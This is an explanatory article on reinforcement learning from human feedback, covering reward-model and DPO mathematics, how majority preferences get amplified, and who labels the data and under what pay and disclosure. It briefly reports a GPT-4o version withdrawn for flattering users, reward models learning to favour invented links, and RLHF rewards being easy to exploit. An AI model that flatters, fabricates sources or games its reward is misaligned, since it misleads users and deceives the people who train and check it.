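# Who labels the human preferences used to train AI models, and how outside groups can take part

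## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it to make these predictions on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any passage fluently, but some of its likely continuations are useless, false or abusive. Developers therefore put it through further stages, together called post-training, which include RLHF. People, here called labellers, compare responses to the same request and record which is better. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give responses scores that predict the labellers' choices, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

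Researchers first used the method in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. The best-known early application to a general assistant is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in unusual detail. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Newer models have since replaced InstructGPT, but its labelling process is still a standard reference.

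### One prompt and two responses

In a made-up example, a user asks, "Should I tell my boss that I am looking for another job?" Response A gives reasons for and against and asks about the user's circumstances. Response B advises saying nothing until the user has a signed offer. A labeller reads both and picks A.

By the time a labeller chooses between answers, other people have already decided much of what that choice can express. If no prompt concerns leaving a job, for example, no labeller can record a view on how a model should respond to a question about it. OpenAI took most of InstructGPT's prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions in a test interface, with a limit of 200 per customer, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. Labellers wrote the earliest prompts themselves because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older models.

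The model writes the responses that labellers compare, so a labeller who thinks the right answer depends on whether the boss has punished people for leaving can choose that answer only if the model happened to generate it. *Preference Data*, Lambert's textbook chapter on collecting labels, points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. InstructGPT's labellers did write their own answers, for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, in an earlier stage that trained the model to imitate those answers, but the later comparisons used the model's text.

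The developer also writes the instructions. In an early language-model project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers sent the labelling firm Scale AI a written description of the task and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Instructions can differ even within one project. When a request was potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues gave priority to helping the user in labelling for training, but in the final evaluations they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could therefore compare the same two responses under each set of instructions and correctly give opposite labels.

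The developer's basic record of a comparison contains only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), timestamps are often available too, but the labeller's identity is not reliably available. The basic record does not include reasons, so if one labeller picks response A because it respects the user's judgement and another picks it because it is longer, their records are identical.

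### Pairs, rankings, ratings and rubrics

A choice between two responses is the simplest format. Developers use several others, and most of them end up as pairs anyway.

| Format | What the person provides | What reaches training |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | A choice between two responses, sometimes with a strength such as "much better" | Usually just the winner and the loser |
| Ranking | An order of K responses to one prompt | K(K−1)/2 pairs |
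| Rating | A number, say 1 to 5, for a single response | A pair made from a higher-rated and a lower-rated response; often the number is only kept as background data |
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on a single response | The verdict itself, with algorithms designed for one-sided signals |
| Rubric | Written criteria for a good response to the prompt | A score for how well the response meets the criteria |

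Labellers save time by ranking several responses at once instead of comparing them pair by pair. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between 4 and 9 responses, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. But those pairs all reflect one person's view of one prompt, and when the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their contributions to training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from outweighing one with four. Because each ranking yields several pairs, a dataset of a million comparisons may come from far fewer rankings.

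Training mostly discards how strongly labellers prefer one response over another. Anthropic's early interface offered an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced it to a binary signal for the reward model. A labeller who rejects a response as slightly clumsy therefore counts the same as one who rejects it as dangerous.

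Comparing answers is easy because the labeller need not explain the choice, and people can usually recognise a better answer more easily than they can write a good one. Someone who writes a rubric has to state in advance what makes an answer better. Other people can then inspect and reuse those criteria, though the rubric won't cover anything its writer did not think of. InstructGPT's labellers did something in between. Besides giving each response an overall rating from 1 to 7, they answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement. OpenAI collected these as additional data about the outputs, and fitted the reward model to the rankings.

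### From labels to scores

To build a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model that had already been through the imitation stage, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a single number for a prompt and response. The labels contain no numbers to copy, only winners and losers, so the developer needs a rule connecting the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

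P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the scores are equal, a labeller has an even chance of picking A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

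Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far higher than the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher.

Suppose 100 labellers see the two answers to the job question, and 60 pick A. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6 and the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. At that gap the average loss is about 0.673. It would be 0.693 with no gap and 0.927 with a gap of 2, because each of the 40 labels for B would then contribute a loss of more than 2. The minority's labels keep the gap small, and at this stage the reward model still contains a fair record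 of the split.

### How 60% becomes 98%

The language model itself comes next. The developer gives it prompts with no labels attached (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. If that were all, the model would move towards whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, including text unlike anything a labeller ever saw. So the developer subtracts a penalty for departing from the starting model. Write π(y) for the probability that the model now gives response y and π_start(y) for the probability it gave at the start. Training maximises the average of

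r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π_start(y)]

over the responses that the model generates. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of departure. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal solution:

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In the job question, the score gap between A and B is 0.405, which becomes 4.05 when divided by a β of 0.1. If the model began by giving A and B equally often, A is now e^4.05, or about 58, times as likely as B, so it appears about 98% of the time.

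Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that in general, when there are two responses, each one's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times its share of the labels raised to the power 1/β. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. In their example, when 80% of labels favour one response and β = 0.1, the trained model gives that response 99.9999% of the time. A model that started with equal probabilities would reproduce the 60/40 split only at β = 1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that with no penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scoring response.

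The figure of 98% is an idealisation, and it depends on several assumptions.

- **The model starts at 50/50.** Had it begun by giving A only 10% of the time, the same labels and the same β would bring A to about 86%, and from a start of 1% to about 37%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a response with no starting probability stays at zero whatever the labellers prefer.
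- **The 60 and the 40 all reach the reward model.** Often they don't. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to model training, report that many prominent developers take the majority vote first and discard the rest as noise. The data then show A winning outright, and a 60/40 split looks the same as 95/5.
- **The reward model recovers the gap exactly.** A real one has to fit thousands of other prompts with the same parameters, so the score gap on the job question also depends on what labellers preferred elsewhere.
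- **Training reaches the ideal solution and keeps the scale of the scores.** Real runs stop earlier. Some algorithms also rescale scores within each group of responses. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, work out that with such rescaling a single successful response among 16 gets the same push whether it beats the others by 1.0 or by 0.1. The size of the gap then has no effect at all, and they dropped the rescaling in a stage where the rewards were noisy.
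- **There are only two responses.** With many, one set of scores may not match every pairwise split. Halpern and colleagues show what happens then, given unlimited data and freely adjustable scores. Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the average chance of beating an alternative drawn at random. That favours answers that few people mind over answers that some love and others hate. It also makes the ranking depend on which alternatives the model happened to generate.

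Whether the jump to 98% is a fault depends on why the labellers disagreed. If A is correct and 40 people misread it, amplifying the majority corrects their error, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority helps when labels are noisy. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that if half of all people hold a misconception, nobody wants a model that repeats it half the time. The job question is different because caution and candour towards an employer are both defensible. Training a model to give one of them 98% of the time settles a dispute that the labellers left unsettled. The formula is the same in both cases because the stored labels do not distinguish between them.

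### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the ideal solution above and solves it for the score:

r(y) = β · ln[π(y)/π_start(y)] + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in the language model's own probabilities:

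loss = −ln σ(β · ln[π(chosen)/π_start(chosen)] − β · ln[π(rejected)/π_start(rejected)])

The developer can minimise this loss directly on the stored pairs, without reinforcement learning or new responses. In the job example, the loss is lowest when β times the log-ratio of A to B equals 0.405, which again puts A at 98%. DPO changes the engineering but not how a majority preference affects the model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical paper on what labels are for, accordingly treats almost all of its analysis of RLHF as applying to DPO too.

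The choice affects how easily outsiders can check the result. A reward model is a separate model that an outsider could, in principle, test by giving it two answers and seeing which scores higher. Zhao (2026), in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University, notes that DPO leaves no such model to audit, which makes biases harder to detect. DPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, whereas reinforcement learning scores what the model currently produces, which is why Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning.

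### Labels from models

AI feedback replaces the labeller with another model. In Anthropic's version, called Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model uses them to judge responses. Zhao describes this as shifting the human work from labelling outputs to defining principles.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used one small open model to write user requests based on randomly chosen character descriptions, and two responses to each request. A larger model then compared the two responses 32 times, in shuffled order, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the label. Each example cost between one and two cents, compared with an estimated $1.30 for human data, which they calculated from what an earlier project had paid its workers.

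They then spent equal sums on each kind of data and trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off. Human data improved the models little at those budgets. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarisation.

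The price gap is so wide that the practical conclusion probably holds despite considerable error, at least for small models. The experiment is much weaker evidence about whose judgement is better. An AI judge decided which trained model had won. The researchers checked that judge on 50 comparisons per task against two labellers, both of whom had co-written the paper. The judge agreed with the labellers 66% to 78% of the time, while the labellers agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. The training also began by imitating the chosen responses, so the two datasets differed in text quality as well as in who had labelled them.

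### How much still depends on people

People contributed directly to InstructGPT's post-training at two points. They wrote answers for the model to imitate, and they ranked responses to train its reward model. Chang and colleagues describe a different pipeline from 2026, in which Rufus-Air goes through eight stages. The model first imitates public data, much of it written by models. It then trains on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer or run the code, and on instruction-following, where a model scores responses against a rubric. Three stages of tool use follow. RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to exploit, and the researchers wanted to expose the model to it as briefly as possible.

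Even the last stage used no new human labels. The researchers took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, but did not train on the human judgments in it. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, provided the scores, so human preferences reached Rufus-Air indirectly, through whatever data Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People carefully labelled a comparatively small set, using search engines and AI assistants where needed but making the final decision themselves. The developers used these labels to pick the best version of the reward model in each round, to find the kinds of comparison it got wrong, and to give worked examples to the language models that labelled the rest. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the remaining tens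 of millions were labelled without people. Because comparatively few human judgements steered a very large number of machine ones, those few have a lot of influence but are hard to trace in the finished assistant.

The preference stage may be a small part of such a pipeline, but it covers things the other stages don't. Chang and colleagues say that none of the earlier stages explicitly checked final responses for harmful or incoherent content. In their results, the last stage raised the model's win rate in creative writing from 39% to 53%, as judged by another AI model, but barely changed its mathematics scores. There is no automatic check for tone, tact or how a model handles a question like the one about the job.

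Rufus-Air is a poor guide to the largest commercial assistants, though, because its makers wanted a recipe that others could reproduce from public material, and a company with a large budget has no such constraint. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and that a smallish contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks. He also reports that, apart from comparisons, the human work developers buy is now mainly writing prompts and doing tasks at the limit of what models can do. Teams new to RLHF often use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human labels.

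According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), Lambert, Gilbert and Zick complained that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously, but Skywork's reward models are now free to download and test. To repeat the 60% calculation for a particular commercial assistant, an outside group would still need to know how the labels split, whether the developer merged them by majority vote, the value of β, and how many of the labels came from people.

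## Who does the labelling

Developers get preference labels from general contractors and crowdworkers, specialists, users who click or vote, and AI models used as judges. They have described their general contractors in some detail, mostly in papers from 2020 to 2022, but publish much less about the other groups or their current labellers. Outsiders therefore rely on trade unions, journalists and non-profit researchers, most of whom study data work as a whole rather than preference labelling.

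### OpenAI's forty contractors

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Because some customer prompts touched on controversial subjects, the researchers wanted labellers who could spot harmful text and understood what different groups would find offensive. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive passages, ranked model responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these answers as a partial substitute for demographic balance.

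The researchers checked how often each applicant's flags and rankings matched their own, with a soft cut-off of 75%, and looked for an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The final choice was subjective. Screening like this is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, lists agreement with experts and agreement with other labellers as the two standard criteria. Applicants who often disagreed with the researchers were less likely to be hired, so InstructGPT's labels probably understate how much disagreement OpenAI would have found in a wider group.

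The people who passed went through an induction, followed written instructions that the researchers kept revising, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. They had to work out what the user wanted, and skip the prompt if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, they were asked to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The researchers acknowledged that a labeller might misread a prompt someone else had written.

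On average, any two of these labellers picked the same response 72.6% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers and kept its labels out of training, to test whether people whose labels had not been used would also like InstructGPT's responses. This group did not take the screening test, but its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. So the screening did not obviously make labellers agree more, although the two groups may have judged different responses.

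Those rates are close to the rates at which researchers agree with each other. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but leaving out labellers with poor agreement rates did not help.

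Only 19 of InstructGPT's labellers answered OpenAI's voluntary survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a degree. Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points, so these figures are rough at best. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of developers' published documents, misquotes the survey by reporting that 53% of the labellers were based in Southeast Asia, a figure that comes from a question about ethnicity.

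### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic recruited more loosely for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It invited US workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations with the model and kept the workers who wrote well and varied their subjects, expecting them to judge the answers better too. After adding people from Upwork, Anthropic had about 30 "select" workers, around half from each site. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mainly on attacking the model.

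A worker chatted with the model, which offered two responses at each turn, and continued from the one that seemed more helpful and honest. In the red-teaming task, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one they had checked closely. They collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

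Anthropic did not filter crowdworkers by how often they agreed with its researchers. The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. OpenAI's 72.6% is not directly comparable, because it measures how often labellers agreed with one another, and OpenAI had chosen them partly because they agreed with its researchers. Anthropic also found agreement hard to interpret in open-ended conversations. Good responses are harder to tell apart when the subject is difficult, so people who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. A strict cut-off might have removed some of the people asking the most useful questions.

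In its detailed instructions, Anthropic warned workers that the model invents websites and told them to be very suspicious of any link. Workers still often preferred responses with dead links. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking. A reward model trained on these choices will partly reward made-up sources.

All the workers were in the United States. Anthropic had tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workers and found the quality considerably lower, though it based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Among the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 68% were white, 71% had a degree and nobody was over 54. OpenAI's and Anthropic's labellers were therefore very different groups, and neither resembled the public of any country.

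The number of labellers on a project can also overstate how many people had much influence. OpenAI used 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), a model that searches the web before answering, but five of them produced about half of the data.

### Labellers with credentials

Contractors without specialist training can tell which of two emails is more polite, but probably not which of two proofs is correct or which drug dose is safe. As models have improved, developers have had more reason to pay people who can. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier platform all recruit for this work. AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive* describes US intermediaries hiring doctors, lawyers, scientists and people with PhDs for the large technology companies. A newsletter is weak evidence for the size of this shift, but its account fits Lambert's report that developers now buy a lot of work at the limit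 of what models can do.

The move towards educated labellers began before the current boom. Surge AI supplied 46 of WebGPT's 56 contractors in 2021, and most of the 56 had at least an undergraduate degree. Candidates first did a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons, gave the same ones to every labeller and tracked the agreement rate, which ended at 74%. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average.

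That way of checking works only if the researchers can recognise the right answer. If a developer hires a cardiologist because nobody on its staff can judge the responses, its staff can't check the cardiologist's work either. The developer presumably has to hire a second cardiologist or wait for cases where the outcome is known.

Preference labelling may not have grown at the same rate as these platforms, because their revenue also includes specialists' work writing problems, model answers and rubrics. A credential does not necessarily bring a better contract. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation published by the Dutch non-profit SOMO in March 2026, Silva classes Mercor as a crowdwork platform, alongside Scale AI and Clickworker.

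### Users who click or vote

Developers also use judgements that people made for other reasons, such as votes on Stack Exchange, which alone yields millions of comparison pairs. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, treating readers' upvotes as a preference, before using any labels from its crowdworkers. Meta likewise started training Llama 2's reward models on public datasets, including Stack Exchange votes, while its own labelling was under way.

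The developer does not recruit, instruct or pay these voters, and it knows little about who they are. They also judged answers written by people, usually to questions on specialised forums, so their votes may be a poor guide to how an assistant should handle a request for personal advice. An answer posted early has more time to collect votes than a better one posted late. People also vote for several reasons at once. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes instructions for an AI judge predicting Reddit votes, with a reminder that readers often upvote answers for being interesting and entertaining as well as helpful.

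Some preference data comes from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat product. These users know what they were asking for, which InstructGPT's contractors could only guess. But they usually see one response instead of two, may not know whether it is correct, and are only the minority of users who click. They may also prefer responses that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to that version's training signal.

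OpenAI's customers supplied prompts for InstructGPT, but not labels. The two roles are easy to confuse. Chalkidis, for example, wonders how OpenAI could have collected comparisons from untrained customers for about 41,000 prompts.

### AI judges

To set up an AI judge, a developer chooses a model and writes a prompt. The prompt in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tells the judge that it is an expert rater of harmful responses. It asks the judge to consider whether a response is offensive, helps with something dangerous or illegal, or gives sensitive advice without modesty or care, and then to reply yes or no. Human labellers could work from almost the same text, but forty contractors would each read it a little differently. With an AI judge, one model's reading of a short prompt, which one employee may have written, determines every label in the dataset.

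Labels from AI judges cost a small fraction of what human labels do, as in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. But developers check AI judges mainly by comparing their verdicts with a small set of human ones, so the quality of the human labels still matters.

Chalkidis reports that Meta and Alibaba acknowledge, in their documents for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, that models generated most of the training data. This includes several kinds of training data, so the share of preference labels that came from AI judges could be higher or lower. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their most recent documents in his audit, do not explain how they use human preference data or confirm that they still use any.

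### Between the developer and the labeller

There is now usually at least one company between an AI developer and its labellers, whereas in 2022 a researcher at Anthropic could message a labeller on Slack. The developer signs a contract with an intermediary, which finds the workers, sets many of their terms and pays them. Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract people to serve a client. Others run platforms where a large pool of people take tasks online as independent contractors.

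Silva identified 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit around the world. The mapping relies on media reports, union statements and company publications, so 30 is a minimum. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants are among the most widely used. For the whole market, Silva cites a figure of almost 500 companies from the business database Crunchbase. That figure covers all AI data collection and labelling, and it is not known how many of those companies have ever handled preference labels.

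The workers are harder to find than the companies. According to DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026), technology companies in richer countries send data work to poorer ones, where most people get it through global task platforms, though some work for local companies or call centres. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) combined a questionnaire with records that workers had obtained through their legal right to see data held about them. The researchers knew of only two recent projects that had attempted similar maps.

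A few large clients dominate the intermediaries' business, and Silva found cases where a single client brought in between 14% and 48% of an intermediary's revenue. In 2024 Google ended a contract that had supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue, and said it would move the work to new suppliers. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google then cut ties with Scale AI, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's plans, and other clients left too. A month later Scale AI announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. In its reply to SOMO, Scale AI said that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to what its contributors earn or to the work available to them.

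### Pay

Reports on "the workers who train AI" often group people who rank chatbot answers with people who outline pedestrians for self-driving cars or attack models in safety tests. Pay can differ quite a lot between these jobs, so it helps to sort the published figures by type of work.

OpenAI did not publish a pay rate for InstructGPT. In its satisfaction survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair and the other two were neutral, though people who choose to answer a client's survey may well be the happier ones. Anthropic said it tried to pay significantly more than California's minimum wage, and gave exact pay figures for a related project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). *DOC* (2022), an academic study of machine-written stories, gives a pay rate for comparisons on Surge AI.

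| Work | Reported pay | Preference labels for training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses for InstructGPT | No rate published | Yes |
| Choosing responses for Anthropic, 2022 | Aimed well above California's minimum wage | Yes |
| Attacking Anthropic's models, 2022 | $7.50–9.50 per five conversations on Mechanical Turk, or $20 an hour on Upwork | Not the main purpose |
| Comparing stories on Surge AI, 2022 | $1.20 each, intended to give about $20 an hour | No, academic evaluation |
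| Working on Google's AI model through Appen, US, 2023 | $10 an hour, raised to $14.50 | Possibly |
| Labelling self-driving-car data for Scale AI, Philippines | Below the legal minimum, according to workers | No |

The lowest pay in this table is for work unrelated to preferences, so it isn't evidence of what RLHF labellers earn. Nor does the table show that preference labellers are well paid today. The two rows that clearly concern preference labels are four years old and come from developers describing their own conduct. The table has no current rate for specialists on Mercor, Surge AI or Outlier. Even an advertised hourly rate would be weak evidence of earnings without the number of hours on offer and the platform's rules on unpaid tests and rejected tasks.

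Wider studies suggest that poor conditions are common. AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. They concluded that the problems already known from poorer countries are also widespread in the United States. Fairwork, a research project that scores digital platforms on how they treat workers, has assessed four of the intermediaries on SOMO's list, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Fairwork also found that workers in poorer countries face substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they do the same tasks for the same client equally well.

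The companies dispute parts of this. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates that give every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage, and that it offers wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation overly subjective in key areas. It said contributors choose when and how much they work, and safeguards keep their earnings at or above local minimum wages. Amazon pointed to its supply-chain standards, which require suppliers to treat workers with dignity and respect. Silva argues that outsiders can't check whether such policies work as long as the companies keep their suppliers and contracts private.

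### What developers disclose

Chalkidis checked the documentation of six model families from five companies against ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its labellers. He graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account. Only the developers of GPT, Claude and Llama had ever provided high-quality information, and all three did so in early projects. After that, their disclosure fell sharply or stopped.

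| Model family | Fullest account of its labellers | In later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | InstructGPT's screening, instructions and survey | Nothing further on hiring |
| Anthropic's Claude | The 2022 paper on crowdworkers | For Claude 3 and 4, a statement that several data work platforms engage and manage the workers |
| Meta's Llama | Llama 2's tests of grammar, reading and sensitive topics, possibly only for people who wrote answers | For Llama 4, a mention of "vendors" |
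| Google's Gemini | A statement that "certain" projects consider diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity | Nothing further on hiring |
| Google's Gemma | A mention of "human raters" | Nothing further on hiring |
| Alibaba's Qwen | A mention of annotators who rank responses | Labelling criteria, but nothing on the people |

Anthropic's statement is the most informative of the later ones. It lists the workers' tasks, which include choosing preferred outputs, evaluating responses against a broad range of criteria and testing models for safety problems. It also states that the platforms, not Anthropic, are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. It does not name the platforms or report how many people work on them, where they live, what they earn or how often they agree.

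The audit is a working paper, and one person assigned all the grades. Its two errors about InstructGPT are a reason to check its other details against the originals. The overall decline is hard to dispute, since anyone can compare InstructGPT's appendix with GPT-5's documentation, but the reason is less clear. Chalkidis suggests that companies may be keeping trade secrets, that they now write mostly about new capabilities, that they may have little new to report on human feedback, and that AI feedback has replaced much of the human work. A missing description could therefore mean a large hidden workforce or hardly any labellers. The audit stops at GPT-5, in August 2025. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and the audit doesn't cover the 2026 system cards.

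Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides a second check by scoring developers on 100 indicators. The newest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which made several indicators more demanding and added companies it had not scored before. The average also covers far more than labour. The previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), named labour as an area where most or all developers had stayed opaque in two successive rounds. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all refused in 2025 to disclose which human annotation services they used.

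### How working conditions can affect the labels

Hurried, insecure or isolated labellers could plausibly give worse labels, but the direct evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that labellers work under these conditions.

The clearest observations concern the method of payment. Anthropic paid its Upwork workers by the hour and its Mechanical Turk workers by the task. It noticed that paying by the task encouraged quicker conversations, while hourly pay made it easier to encourage very high-quality ones. These observations came from running the project, not from an experiment, and they concern the conversations, not the accuracy of the labels. At $1.20 per comparison, a labeller who spends 3.6 minutes on each earns $20 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes, the average for WebGPT, earns $7.20. Taking that extra time to check facts cuts hourly pay by almost two thirds, which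 may be part of the reason labellers let errors through. This can't be shown for the dead links in Anthropic's data, since the researchers had not expected labellers to do much checking.

Insecure work could distort labels in a way that is harder to notice. Silva describes platforms that pay for a task only if the client approves the result. A labeller who prefers response B but suspects that the client expects A therefore has a financial reason to choose A. If many labellers reason this way, they will agree more often and the data will look better, but the labels will record their guesses about the client instead of their own preferences. This is an inference from the incentives. Testing it would require giving similar labellers the same pairs with and without the threat of rejection.

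Turnover among labellers may also affect the labels. Anthropic thought that the quality of its crowdworkers' labels probably improved as the project went on. If so, a client that switches suppliers loses some of that experience. The new labellers may also have different preferences, which the reward model would then learn without anyone having decided that it should. Google's move away from Appen could have had these effects, but no published measurement shows whether the labels changed.

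Researchers who are in close contact with labellers can correct problems early. When Anthropic's workers pointed out that a slower version of the model was slowing them down, Anthropic raised their pay rate. Workers who deal only with a platform may have nobody to tell about such problems, although some intermediaries may pass complaints on.

Confidentiality probably makes this worse. Anthropic instructed its red-teaming workers not to share any details of the project, and developers have ordinary commercial reasons to ask for that. Secrecy stops outsiders from finding out who the labellers are, though there is no evidence that it makes individual labels less accurate. A nurses' association, for example, could not learn from any of the newer documents in Chalkidis's audit whether any nurse had judged a commercial assistant's medical answers.

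## Three roles a labeller can have

If the nurses' association learned that nurses had judged an assistant's medical answers, it would still need to know what the developer wanted from them. The nurses might have applied the developer's policy on medical advice to cases its staff had no time to read, in which case the developer could overrule them whenever it liked. They might have reported what they know about drugs and patients, which the developer would be foolish to ignore. Or they might have decided, on patients' behalf, how cautious the assistant should be, in which case the developer would have a duty to comply even where it disagreed.

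Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, he argues that developers rarely state which role they intend, although the choice affects whom they should recruit, what they should ask and how they should treat disagreement.

### Copying, informing or deciding

A labeller in the extension role tries to give the answer the developer would have given. The developer's view is the only standard, so a label is wrong if the developer disagrees with it.

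A labeller in the evidence role gives the developer a reason to believe something. That belief may be about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about a community's views, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive. In both cases, the label can be right or wrong by a standard the developer does not control.

When labellers have authority, the developer has a reason to act on their labels whether or not it finds them persuasive. The labels count because of who the labellers are, much as a vote counts without proof that the voter was right. Coyne doubts that a single labeller could have this authority, but he thinks a group could if it were a random or representative selection of the population and the developer had agreed to be bound. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

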